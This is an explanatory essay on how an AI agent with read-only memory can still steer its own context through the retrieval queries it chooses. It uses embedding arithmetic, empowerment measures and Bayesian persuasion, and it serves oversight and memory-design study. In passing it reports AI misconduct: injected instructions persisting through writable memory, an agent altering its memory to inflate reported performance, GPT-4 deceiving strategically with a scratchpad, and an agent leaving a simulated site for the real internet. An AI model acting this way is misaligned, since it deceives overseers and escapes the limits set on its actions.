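# How an AI Model's Choice of Retrieval Queries Shapes Its Own Context When Its Memory Is Read-Only

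## Read-only memory and who chooses what the model reads

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its context is all the text that conditions its next output: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, and any documents that other software inserts. Training sets the model's parameters and ordinary use does not change them, so nothing from a conversation carries over once the surrounding software discards the context.

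Many products now run a model as an agent. The model outputs a request, such as a command to open a file. A program carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model produces its next output from the longer text. A session is one continuous run, from the initial context until the software discards it. Claude Managed Agents is a service on which developers run agents built on Anthropic's Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each session there starts with a fresh context by default, and any state the agent built up is lost when the session ends.

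A memory store fills that gap by keeping a collection of texts outside the model, such as a user's preferences or a project's conventions, that stays available from one session to the next. In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) thinks that putting the agent's whole history into every context instead is unlikely to work, because reprocessing it at every step wastes computation, the history of an agent that runs for decades would outgrow even a very long context, and current models already do worse when the context gets very long. So software loads only part of the store, and something has to determine which part.

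### How a query picks out text

A common method is top-k retrieval with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The retrieval system computes an embedding for every stored note in advance. When a query arrives, the system embeds it too, scores each note by how closely its embedding matches the query's, and returns the k notes with the highest scores. If each embedding's squared entries add up to 1, a standard score is the sum of the products of corresponding entries.

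Suppose a purchasing assistant has three notes about a supplier named Harlow, and k is 2. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two invented numbers per text to show the arithmetic. The query "complaints about Harlow" has the embedding (0.96, 0.28), and "reasons to stay with Harlow" has (0.28, 0.96).

| Stored note | Embedding | Score for "complaints about Harlow" | Score for "reasons to stay with Harlow" |
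|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow delivered late in March | (1, 0) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Harlow replaced the faulty parts free of charge | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Harlow charges less than its three rivals | (0, 1) | 0.28 | 0.96 |

The query about complaints returns the late delivery and the replaced parts. The query about reasons to stay, run on the same unchanged store, returns the low price and the replaced parts, so the late delivery doesn't enter the context.

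The developer sets k. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, includes a memory service that searches past conversations by embedding. The sample configuration in Google's *Memory* sets k to 5 and uses a distance threshold of 0.6 to screen out poor matches. Other stores don't use embeddings. ADK's simplest memory service matches keywords, and Claude Managed Agents presents a store as a directory of files, which the agent opens by path. Here, "query" means any request that determines which stored items come back, including a search string or a file path.

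### Why designers forbid writing

Read-only memory is a store whose contents the model can read but cannot add to, change or delete. Designers want this for several reasons, which don't all address the same concern.

One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent processes, such as a web page, and the model follows them. Writable memory can make the damage outlast the session. *MemHarmBench* (2026) explains that an agent may save the planted text as though it were one of its standing rules and still follow it in later sessions that never load the page, although keeping a rule need not lead to acting on it. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Using agent memory* similarly warned customers that a successful injection could write malicious content to a store, which later sessions would then read as trusted memory. Anthropic advised mounting as read-only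 any store that the agent does not need to modify. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a looser policy in which only curated processes may save to long-term stores and text from users is quarantined until someone has vetted it.

DeChant proposes that agents should not be able to edit their own memories, because the memories have to stay accurate. For example, a system whose reward depends on performance that it reports from memory might score higher by altering its memory of what it did than by doing anything differently. He acknowledges that something must create the memories in the first place, and he wants users to still be able to add and delete them.

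Read-only memory also helps keep sessions separate. A writable store lets a model leave notes for later sessions, which developers often want. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces one agent's standing instructions, which tell it to put anything worth remembering in a file, since "mental notes" do not survive a restart, and to document its mistakes so that "future-you" avoids them. But the model can also write things to the store that nobody asked for, and later sessions can read those too. A session with a read-only store cannot use that store to pass anything on, so an overseer who wants to know what shaped a later session has one fewer place to look.

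DeChant argues that an agent deceiving people over a long, multi-stage plan has to keep track of what it has done and what it has told them, which is hard without memory. The experimental evidence he offers is thin. In a simulation that pressured GPT-4 to perform an illegal act, the model engaged in strategic deception about three times as often with a text scratchpad as without one. DeChant himself calls the scratchpad a crude form of memory, and the result is weak evidence about notes that pass between sessions. His argument about what a long deception requires does not depend on this result.

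An agent with read-only memory cannot record what it learns. Anthropic reports in its launch announcement, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, that agents at the Japanese firm Rakuten made 97% fewer first-pass errors with memory. This is a vendor's success story, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests why products tend to ship with writing switched on. Anthropic gives agents read and write access to memory stores unless the developer restricts it. Zep, a vendor of agent memory, made new connections to its memory writable by default in August 2026, though administrators can still set them to read-only.

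### What the ban leaves in place

Forbidding writes removes one kind of influence, the power to put new text where a later context will include it. It does not touch the power to determine which existing text enters the present context. Wherever the model sets the query, its output at one step helps to decide what it will be reading at the next. In the Harlow example, an assistant that searches for complaints goes on to produce its recommendation from one pair of notes, and an assistant that searches for reasons to stay produces it from another. (To say that a model "chooses" a query means only that its output fixes the query. The word implies nothing about intention.)

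This route, from the model's choice of queries and items to its own later context, is the selection channel. It restores some of the influence that the ban on writing removed. Selection is weaker than writing in one way, because a model that only selects cannot bring in a sentence that nobody has stored. But the model can still decide which stored items enter its context and in what order, and a ban on writing was never meant to control those choices. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), which treats persistent memory as a security boundary of its own, calls for separate controls over writing, retention, retrieval and deletion.

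No published study appears to have directly measured how a model's choice of queries shapes its context when its memory is read-only. The closest evidence comes from agents that search document collections. These agents also write their own queries, but the texts they search are usually not records of their own or their users' past.

### Two separate settings

Current products let developers decide separately whether a model can write to a memory store and whether it chooses what to read from it.

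In Claude Managed Agents, the developer attaches a memory store when creating the session. Anthropic's *Resources* reference page lists an access field with two possible values, `read_write` and `read_only`. With `read_only`, the platform mounts the store as a read-only filesystem, which rejects any write whether or not the model follows instructions. Reading works the same under both values. The agent lists the directory and opens files with its ordinary file tools, and the store may hold up to 10,000 files. The platform automatically adds a short description of each store to the system prompt, along with up to 4,096 characters of guidance from the developer. Anthropic's sample guidance includes an instruction to check the store before starting any task, but the agent still chooses which files to open.

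Access is set separately for each session a store is attached to, so the same store can be read-only in one session and writable in another. A session can have up to eight stores, each with its own setting. Anthropic's launch announcement gives the example of a read-only organisation-wide store alongside writable per-user stores. An agent with that arrangement can still leave notes in the per-user stores.

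Google Cloud's *Memory Bank quickstart with ADK* describes two tools for reading memory. `PreloadMemoryTool` retrieves memories at the start of every turn and places them in the system instruction. `LoadMemoryTool` runs only when the model decides it needs memories to answer, and the model also writes the search query. Google's example query is "discussion project X last week". In the source code of adk-rs, an independent Rust version of the toolkit, the preloading tool searches for entries relevant to the user's input.

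The quickstart's example of preloading is a voice assistant in a car. In one session, the user mentions being comfortable at 71 degrees. In the next, the user complains about the temperature without giving a number. The toolkit fetches the stored preference before the model produces any output, so the model sets 71 degrees without having issued a query.

Saving is another setting in ADK. The developer's application calls a function that turns a conversation into memories, often through a callback, a piece of code that runs automatically after the agent's turn. The quickstart includes such a callback, so its agent's conversations are added to the memory store even though the model has no tool for writing. Google's first example of preloading omits the callback, so its conversations are not saved.

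The Model Context Protocol, a standard that many AI applications share, lets an application connect to outside servers that hold data or perform actions. It classifies what the servers offer by who controls its use. The protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them itself, although the application may ask the user to approve each call. Resources, such as file contents, are "application-controlled", meaning that the application decides what to attach. Prompts, which are templates such as slash commands, are "user-controlled". The same labels appear in the protocol's *Server Features* (2024), part of its first published revision.

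In the protocol's travel-planning example, a user picks out a calendar, a file of travel preferences and the record of an earlier trip to Spain. The application reads these and gives them to the model, which then calls tools to search for flights and hotels. A server could instead put the same trip records behind a search tool, and then the model would choose what to read. Tools may read or write, so the label "model-controlled" does not show whether memory is protected from changes. An application may also pass a resource along whole, search it with embeddings, or let an AI system select from it, and in the last case a model is still choosing.

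The two questions give four combinations, and the products above cover three of them. The fourth is a model that can write to its memory but does not choose what it reads. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent keeps a file of general lessons under a header with instructions to imagine its "future self" reading them. After every reset, the system prompt includes the whole file. For the agent's log of past episodes, only a one-line summary of each entry loads automatically, and the agent has to open the file to read the rest. Cisco's researchers found a similar rule in the version they tested of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which put the first 200 lines of a memory file directly into the system prompt.

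| | Model chooses what to read | Model does not choose what to read |
|---|---|---|
| **Model can write** | Claude Managed Agents with a store attached as `read_write`, the default | The lessons file in *Is this machine playing?*, which the agent writes and the system loads in full after each reset |
| **Model cannot write** | Claude Managed Agents with every store attached as `read_only` | Google's ADK with `PreloadMemoryTool` alone and no callback that saves the session |

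## How each query shapes the next, and how many contexts a model can reach

An agent that can search its memory usually searches more than once, so the selection channel runs as a loop. Write M for the memory store, cₜ for the context at step t, qₜ for the query the model produces at that step, and rₜ for what comes back. One step of the loop is then:

```
qₜ ~ π(· | cₜ)
rₜ = R(qₜ, M)
cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + qₜ + rₜ
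```

Here π is the model, which gives every possible output a probability that depends on the context, and the software draws one output from those probabilities. R is the retrieval system. The plus signs mean that the software appends new text to old. (A real context also takes in user messages and the results of other tools, which the formula leaves out.)

M has no subscript because nothing the model does in the session changes it. The first context and the sequence of queries therefore determine everything the model reads from memory. In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic records each read in the session's event stream as a tool call followed by its result, so a developer can recover the sequence. Another session with write access to the same store can change a file while the first is running, though.

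The purchasing assistant from the earlier example now has a larger store and a search that returns two notes. A user wants to know whether to renew the contract with Harlow.

| Step | Query | Notes returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | complaints about Harlow | Harlow delivered late in March. Harlow replaced the faulty parts free of charge. |
| 2 | why deliveries were late in March | A strike closed the port for two weeks in March. Brandt's orders also came late that month. |
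| 3 | suppliers that do not ship through the port | Osei delivers by road. Osei wants payment in advance. |

The assistant recommends splitting the next order between Harlow and Osei. Its third query mentions a port, which neither the user's question nor the first two notes mentioned. The word came from a note that the second query returned. The second query contained "March" because the first had returned a note about the late delivery. If the software had drawn "reasons to stay with Harlow" at step 1, with the same model, question and store, the assistant would have read about the low price and might have gone on to look up what the rivals charge and whether Harlow discounts longer contracts. The strike and Osei would probably never have come up.

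The context after step 1 also contains "complaints about Harlow". The model wrote that phrase, nobody stored it, and it would stay in the context even if the search had returned nothing. The phrase presupposes complaints, and every later output is conditioned on it. Retrieval gives the model no new power, since its reasoning and earlier replies enter the context the same way, but it does affect how to count the model's influence.

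### Measuring how far queries reach

A measure from research on simple simulated agents fits this loop well. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a general way to score how much control an agent has. Counting its actions doesn't work, because different actions may have the same result: a reader can turn a page with either hand and see the same next page. They used mutual information instead. The mutual information I(A; S) is the number of bits that someone who sees S learns, on average, about A. Empowerment is the largest value it can take:

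E = max I(A; S), over all probability distributions on A

A is a sequence of actions and S is what the agent's sensors register after the last one. If nothing the agent does affects what it senses, E is zero. If each of eight actions reliably leads to its own distinct observation, E is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and if the eight lead to only two observations, E is 1 bit. Because E is a maximum, *empowerment* is potential influence, as *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013) stresses, and an agent may never use it.

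For a model reading from memory, the actions are queries and the observations are results. Klyubin and colleagues allow S to be any function of what happens after the actions, including the whole sequence of results. However, in their formula the agent chooses all its actions in advance, while a model writes its second query after reading the first results. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use a version of empowerment in which each action may depend on everything the agent has seen so far. Over T steps, this empowerment is at most T times log₂ of the number of available actions, and in a deterministic environment it equals log₂ of the number of distinguishable trajectories. A retrieval system is deterministic if the same query always returns the same results from an unchanged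 store. The model's empowerment over its reading is then log₂ of the number of different result sequences its queries could produce.

The original Harlow store, with its three notes and k of 2, is small enough to count by hand. Three notes make three pairs. But a query (x, y) with no negative entries never returns the late delivery and the low price together. For that, the note about replaced parts would have to score below both of the others, which means 0.6x + 0.8y < x and 0.6x + 0.8y < y. The first inequality requires y < x/2 and the second requires y > 3x, and no such x and y exist. Two pairs remain, so one search gives the model 1 bit. (Some queries with two negative entries do return the missing pair, but they score below zero against every note, and a cut-off for poor matches would discard the results.)

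This count and the figures below cover only the results, not the text of the queries, because the model could write the same words in its own reasoning without a memory store. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (the word pieces it reads and writes), the text of a 20-token query could carry up to 332 bits in the context.

### What the measure finds in running agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured a related quantity, effective empowerment, in games, simulated websites and customer-service tools. They drop the maximum and use the actions the model takes. For each state the agent visits, they estimate how many bits of information its action gives about the state a random number of steps later, then average over states. None of these environments was a memory store, but the method would carry over to one.

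Counting states directly fails for text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state but would be counted as two. The EELMA estimator instead turns observations and actions into embeddings and trains two scoring functions. Each function learns to pick the observation that actually came later out of a set whose other observations come from unrelated runs. One function gets the present observation and the action, and the other gets only the present observation. If the action helps to identify the future, the first function scores the true future higher than the second does. The average gap between the two scores estimates how many bits of information the action gives about the future. This estimate is approximate and sometimes comes out negative.

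In a grid-navigation game and the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers could also compute the true value, and the estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with it. Agents not told to reason step by step had much less effective empowerment, with 0.01 bits instead of 0.19 on the grid and 0.09 instead of 0.29 in the Tower of Hanoi. As the games got harder, agents fell further below the maximum that the rules allowed, so that maximum can be a poor guide to how much of it an agent uses.

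On WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, higher effective empowerment went with higher reward in three of the four domains, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. Pooled over the whole benchmark, the correlation was only 0.39. On the Reddit domain, one model left the simulated site for the real internet in 40% of its runs, and it scored high on empowerment despite doing badly on its tasks. In a retail customer-service test, the smaller models scored higher on empowerment because they made up many invalid tool calls and got many different error messages back. An agent that searched its memory erratically could also score high, since varied queries bring back varied notes whether or not the notes help.

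In another experiment, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use a site's administration panel. Typing valid credentials averaged 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. Some memory reads plausibly work like that login. A note that lists the paths of other notes, or mentions a project the model had no reason to search for, lets the model write queries it would not otherwise have written.

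### Counting the sets in a full store

Anthropic limits each store to 10,000 memories, so the choice of one file to open carries at most log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ possible sets of ten different files, or 111 bits. If the order of reading affects the model, it adds another 21.8 bits. With the maximum of eight stores, all full, one read carries up to 16.3 bits and an unordered set of ten about 141.

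A model gets the full figure only if all the files differ, since two identical files count as one, and only if it is equally likely to pick any set. There are no other limits when it opens files by path, so it can pick any of the 2.7 × 10³³ sets.

An agent that opened ten files at random would use all 111 bits without being able to predict what the files contained. To steer towards particular text, the model needs information about the contents, which it gets from file names, the store's description and whatever it has already read. This is one reason the first few reads in a session may matter more than the later ones, although the bit count gives them all equal weight.

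### How the embedding limits the sets

Embedding search is more restrictive than opening files, because it returns a set of notes only if some query vector scores all of them above the rest. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* how the number of embedding dimensions limits the number of such sets. They state their theorem for the case where every set of k documents is retrievable, but the proof works for any collection of retrievable sets, which is the useful form here.

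Let every note and every query be a unit vector, a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1. A set S of k notes is retrievable with margin γ if, for some query, every note in S scores at least 2γ higher than every note outside S. The claim is that at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ different sets of k notes are retrievable with margin γ.

To prove it, take two different retrievable sets, S with query u and T with query w. The sets have the same size, so S contains a note a that T lacks, and T contains a note b that S lacks. Since u scores a above b, and w scores b above a, by at least 2γ each,

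u·(a − b) ≥ 2γ and w·(b − a) ≥ 2γ.

Adding the two gives (u − w)·(a − b) ≥ 4γ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left-hand side is at most the length of u − w times the length of a − b. The length of a − b is at most 2, because a and b each have length 1. So u − w has length at least 2γ, and the same holds for any two of the queries.

Balls of radius γ around the queries do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ around the origin. In d dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to its radius to the power d. If there are N queries, then Nγᵈ ≤ (1 + γ)ᵈ, so N ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ.

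In bits, the limit is d × log₂(1 + 1/γ). Weller and colleagues take a margin of γ = 0.1 as roughly standard in practice, which gives 3.46 bits per dimension. Distinguishing every set of ten from 10,000 notes takes 111 bits, or 32.1 dimensions at that margin. Some sets of ten are therefore out of reach with 32 dimensions or fewer, and from 33 upwards the bound no longer rules any out. Embeddings in use have several hundred to a few thousand dimensions. At 768, the limit is about 2,657 bits, nearly 24 times the 111 needed.

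The bound is also weak because a real search returns its ten best matches however small the gap to the eleventh. The margin only determines whether the same ten would come back after a small change to the query or the notes. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, work out how the margin and the dimension trade off. If any margin above zero is enough, 2k + 1 dimensions suffice, or 21 for ten notes. But in a store of 10,000 notes, the margin they can guarantee for that construction is around 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary computer rounding would wipe out. However many dimensions there are, the best margin that works for every set of k notes is about 1/(2√k). For sets of ten that is 0.16, so a margin of 0.1 is attainable with a long enough embedding. For sets of 100 it is 0.05, so no embedding can make all of them retrievable at 0.1.

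Weller and colleagues also looked for the limit by experiment. They let an optimiser set the query and document vectors freely, and increased the number of documents until it could no longer make every pair retrievable. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that a 512-number embedding reaches this limit at about 500,000 documents, far more than a store of 10,000 notes holds.

### From words to vectors

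A model writes its queries in words, however, and the embedding model, here called a query encoder, turns them into vectors, so the model cannot pick a point in embedding space directly. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested how much this step reduces recall, the share of the right documents that come back, on 20 retrieval datasets with fixed document embeddings. When they computed a vector for each test question aimed directly at the right documents, average recall was 95% or more on nearly all the datasets. When actual encoders produced the vectors from the text of the questions, recall rarely exceeded 50% and was often below 25%.

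Extra training on each dataset's own questions helped little. Weller and colleagues built one of the datasets, LIMIT, from simple questions such as who likes apples, each with exactly two right documents. After this training, the large encoder Qwen3-Embedding-4B answered the training questions perfectly but had a recall of 6.8% on new ones. Keyword search did almost perfectly on LIMIT, so the problem is compressing a question into one vector.

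These experiments tried only one wording per question, so their recall figures understate what an agent could reach by rewording its query and searching again. They also measure success against a list of right answers, even though a poor match still changes what the model reads. But they cast doubt on the idea that a model using embedding search can retrieve whichever ten notes it has in mind. It has considerable influence over what the search returns but much less precision, whereas an agent with file paths has both.

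### Notes that rarely come back

Information-retrieval researchers study the same question from the documents' side. In *Retrievability*, Azzopardi and Vinay note that a retrieval system shapes its users' view of a collection, and propose measuring how it affects their access. *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies* (2024) uses a simple version of this measure, which counts how often each document appears among the top c results for a set of queries. With the two original Harlow queries and c = 2, the note on replaced parts scores 2 and the other notes score 1 each. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, measures how unequal the scores are. It is 0 if every document has the same score and 1 if a single document accounts for every result.

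In embedding search, a few vectors, called hubs, tend to appear among the nearest neighbours of many others, while most appear rarely or never. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) attributes this to the geometry of high-dimensional space, regardless of how the data are distributed, and finds that it gets worse as the dimension grows. A longer embedding therefore loosens the sphere-packing bound but also worsens hubness. *HypRAG* (2026), which embeds texts in a curved space, reports fewer hubs than comparable flat embeddings produce.

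*The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) models what this does to agents that rely on retrieval. Popular topics fill the result lists and push out niche ones. If a store has 300 notes about delivery times and one about a supplier's lapsed insurance, the insurance note is at risk of not being retrieved.

Part of the inequality is arithmetic. In a store of 10,000 notes, 200 searches that return five notes each can reach at most 1,000 of them, so at least 90% stay unread however the vectors are arranged. A low score also depends on which queries the researchers ran, and a model that writes its own queries could write unusual ones. If queries and notes pass through the same encoder, a query that copies a note's exact text gets the same vector as the note. That query scores 1 against the note and less against any note with a different vector, so every distinct note has at least one query that ranks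 it first.

But the model would have to know roughly what the note says before it could write that query. An agent with only a search tool gets no list of what its searches missed. Nothing in its context would suggest looking for lapsed insurance unless the user or another note mentioned it. An agent that can list the directory would at least see a file with "insurance" in its name.

### Reach and effect

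A model can only retrieve text that is already stored in its memory. If no note records that Harlow's insurance has lapsed, none of the 2.7 × 10³³ possible selections contains that fact.

Bit counts also don't measure whether the choice makes any difference. A folder of 5,000 near-identical delivery receipts offers 12.3 bits of choice, but the assistant would make the same recommendation whichever receipt it opened. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. In the settings they construct, an assistant that chooses an interface for a human by maximising the human's empowerment prefers one with broad control over things the human has no use for to one that would let the human attain every goal they might have. In their simulations of random environments, empowerment correlated with two goal-based measures, but the measures agreed on the best state only about half the time.

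The number of possible answers also limits how much information the choice of reading can pass on. If the assistant can only advise renewing the contract or dropping it, its choice of what to read can pass at most 1 bit to the advice, even if the choice itself could carry 111 bits. That bit may be all the user cares about, and the advice can be wrong even when every stored note is true. How often reading changes an answer depends on reliance, which has to be measured in experiments on running agents because it can't be worked out by counting reachable sets.

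## When a selection of true notes misleads the model that made it

Suppose a person has checked every note in the store and deleted whatever was false or malicious. The model can't add anything, so every note it retrieves has been approved. This protects against some dangers, since deleting a planted instruction removes it from every set of notes the model could retrieve. But the reviewer judged the notes one by one, or perhaps all together, and not in every combination the model could retrieve. Ten notes form 1,023 non-empty sets, and a set can mislead even if every note in it is true.

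### Ten true delivery records

Suppose the purchasing assistant has to judge whether Harlow is reliable. Assume that a reliable supplier delivers two orders in three on time, an unreliable one delivers one in three on time, and orders are independent. The store holds accurate records of Harlow's last ten orders, five on time and five late. Before reading them, the assistant has no reason to favour either answer, so the odds that Harlow is reliable are 1:1.

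An on-time delivery is twice as likely from a reliable supplier as from an unreliable one, and a late delivery is half as likely. Each on-time record therefore doubles the odds that the supplier is reliable, and each late record halves them. Reading all ten records, five of each kind, leaves the odds at 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1, a probability of 50%.

Suppose the assistant searches for "Harlow orders that arrived on time" and gets the five on-time records. If it treats them like any other five records, the odds become 2⁵ = 32:1, a probability of 97%. A search for late orders, handled the same way, would give 3%. Every record is true, and a reviewer would have no reason to delete any of them.

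### Why a careful reader cannot steer its own belief

Probability theory offers a reply. The query stays in the context next to its results, so the assistant has what it needs to allow for its own selection. A search for on-time deliveries returns on-time deliveries, and a reader that reasons correctly won't treat them as a random sample. More generally, such a reader cannot expect any query to move its belief in a direction chosen beforehand. ("Belief" here means only the probability that the model's reasoning gives to a claim.)

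Let H be the claim, c the context before the search, q the query and r the result. The software draws q from probabilities that depend only on c, so anyone who already has c learns nothing more about H from q. Averaging the later belief over the possible results gives:

```
Σᵣ P(r | c, q) · P(H | c, q, r)  =  Σᵣ P(H, r | c, q)  =  P(H | c, q)  =  P(H | c)
```

The left-hand side is the expected belief after the search, and the right-hand side is the belief before it. The equality holds for every query, and therefore for any rule that picks queries from the context. It also holds at each later step. Searching until the results look favourable doesn't shift the expected belief either, provided the number of searches is limited.

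In the Harlow example, suppose the assistant knows that the store has ten records and that its search returns at most five, all of them on time. A reliable supplier would have at least five on-time deliveries out of ten 92% of the time, and an unreliable one 21% of the time. Getting five results therefore raises the odds that the supplier is reliable to about 4.3:1, or 81%. If fewer than five come back, the assistant can infer that all the other deliveries were late, and its belief that the supplier is reliable drops to 9% on average. These outcomes have probabilities of 57% and 43%, so the expected belief is 0.57 × 81% + 0.43 × 9% = 50%, the same as before the search.

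This correction depends on how many records the store holds:

| Records in the store | Odds after five on-time results | Probability that Harlow is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32:1 | 97% |
| 10 | 4.3:1 | 81% |
| 20 | 1.2:1 | 54% |
| 100 | almost exactly 1:1 | 50% |

With 100 records, five on-time deliveries would turn up whether or not Harlow was reliable. An agent that can search the store but not list its files may not know which row of the table applies to it.

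### What a fixed average allows

The equality protects even a perfect reader less than it seems to, because it fixes only the average of the reader's later beliefs. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show in *Bayesian Persuasion* that correct reasoning imposes no other restriction. Any spread of later beliefs whose average equals the earlier belief could be produced by some source of information.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and the law requires him to report the outcome in full. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to conviction 30% of the time. Instead, he designs one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent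 ones. It points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. In half of those the defendant is guilty, so the judge convicts. In the other 40% of cases she is certain the defendant is innocent. The probability she assigns to guilt still averages 30%, but she convicts 60% of the time, even though she knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation.

A query is much like the prosecutor's investigation, because the model has to settle on it before the results arrive, and the software adds them to the context whether or not they are favourable. Suppose the assistant recommends renewing Harlow's contract only if the probability that Harlow is reliable is at least 80%. If it reads all ten records, it needs to find six on-time deliveries, which it can expect 43% of the time. If it searches for on-time deliveries and allows correctly for that choice, five are enough, and it recommends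 renewal 57% of the time. In the store with five on-time and five late deliveries, the assistant reasons correctly whichever it searches for, but a search for on-time deliveries leads it to a probability of 81% and a recommendation to renew, while a search for late ones leads it to 19% and no such recommendation.

But an assistant that only wanted the right answer would read all ten records, since that takes almost no effort. The prosecutor gains from a less informative investigation because he wants convictions, while the judge wants correct verdicts. A model would steer itself this way only if something pushed its queries towards an aim other than accuracy.

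### Three ways to lose the protection

#### The reader ignores the selection

The equality fails if the reader doesn't allow for how the notes were chosen. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) defines a receiver's "naive belief" as one that depends only on the disclosed experiments and their outcomes, not on the sender's strategy. The 97% above is a naive belief. If a naive assistant searches only for on-time deliveries, its belief can never drop below 50%, because the search never returns a late record. Over all the stores it might face, its belief after the search averages 92%, though Harlow is reliable only half the time.

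Current models may not reason as the equality requires. *Martingale Score* (2025) finds that changes in language models' beliefs are predictable from their initial beliefs, and in *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) incomplete evidence raised models' confidence in much the same pattern as full evidence did. Neither result covers notes that a model looked up for itself, so that case needs separate experiments.

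#### The notes travel without the query

An agent may hand part of its task to a sub-agent, which is another run of a model with its own context, or the software may replace a long context with a summary to save space. Either way, the notes can reach the next reader without the query that found them. A sub-agent that receives five on-time records under the heading "Harlow's delivery history" has no way to tell from them that five late ones exist.

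Even seeing the query would not be enough for the sub-agent. The choice of query is uninformative only to a reader who has the whole context that produced it. The sub-agent lacks that context, so the choice is evidence about what the main agent had seen, and the sub-agent can only guess what that was. Perhaps the main agent had seen a file called `late_orders` and left it unopened.

Economists have studied a similar reader, a buyer who sees only what an informed seller discloses. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a sealed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say as little as he likes, but may not lie. If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that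 the box is empty. So the seller does best to disclose everything. Economists call this unravelling. It suggests that a suspicious enough reader could get a full account from anyone who is barred from lying.

This argument works only if the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman with N pieces of data about a product, and notes that the result assumes the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". He suggests studying the case where the buyer cannot verify N, which is the sub-agent's position, but leaves it unexplored.

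Milgrom solves a case that resembles top-k retrieval. The buyer knows there are N items but can take in only k of them. The salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. The buyer isn't fooled, but never sees the other N − k items.

A sender may also withhold evidence for innocent reasons. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models the many reasons for withholding verifiable evidence as a randomly varying cost of disclosure that only the sender knows. Summaries leave out most of what they summarise because they are short, so a reader who assumed the worst about every omission would reject nearly every summary. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that, in a broad class of disclosure games, senders can come close to any payoff they could achieve by committing beforehand to a rule for what to reveal, as the prosecutor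 does. Even senders who have to tell the truth may therefore not disclose everything.

A sub-agent also starts from a different belief than the main agent, and the equality describes only what a reader expects of its own belief. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) examines how far such a difference lets one party influence another. In its example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put more effort into a policy, and can run a public experiment on how well the policy works. If the two start from the same belief, no experiment raises the bureaucrat's effort on average. The paper then lets their starting beliefs differ, as they do when the main agent has read the late records and the sub-agent hasn't. The main agent would expect any further honest evidence to lower the sub-agent's confidence, so it could influence the sub-agent in a direction it can predict,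 just by deciding whether to pass more evidence on.

#### Notes that are instructions or examples

Memory stores also hold instructions and examples, which can change what a model does without changing its beliefs about the facts. Kamenica (2019) divides the influences on behaviour into preferences, technology and information, and defines persuasion as influence through information alone. Suppose the store contains two approved notes, "Renew existing suppliers without review if their prices have not risen" and "Ask finance to review any supplier with a late delivery". An assistant that opens only the first will act differently from one that opens only the second, even if both believe the same things about Harlow. Examples can have a similar effect. After reading three curt letters to suppliers, a model is likely to write a curt fourth, even though the letters contain no claims for it to believe.

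No equality of the kind derived above applies here, because probability theory doesn't require a model's average behaviour after reading an instruction to match its behaviour before. A careful reader could treat each instruction as evidence of what the company wants and consider what other instructions the store might hold, and then the equality would apply to its belief about the company's wishes. But developers put conventions in a memory store so that the agent will follow them, and an agent that follows whichever one it finds doesn't do this reasoning.

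### Selective memory as a model of the channel

Economists have also modelled a person who influences their own later beliefs by choosing what to remember. *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) describes someone who receives either bad news about their ability or no news, and later decides whether to attempt something difficult. People give too much weight to immediate effort, so the later self will give up on tasks that the earlier self thinks worthwhile. The earlier self can counter this by making the bad news harder to recall, for example by avoiding reminders of it. It cannot invent good news, and the later self knows that it tends to suppress bad news.

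Let h be the probability that there was no bad news, and λ the probability that the person remembers bad news if there was any. If nothing bad comes to mind, the probability that nothing bad happened is

h / (h + (1 − h)(1 − λ)).

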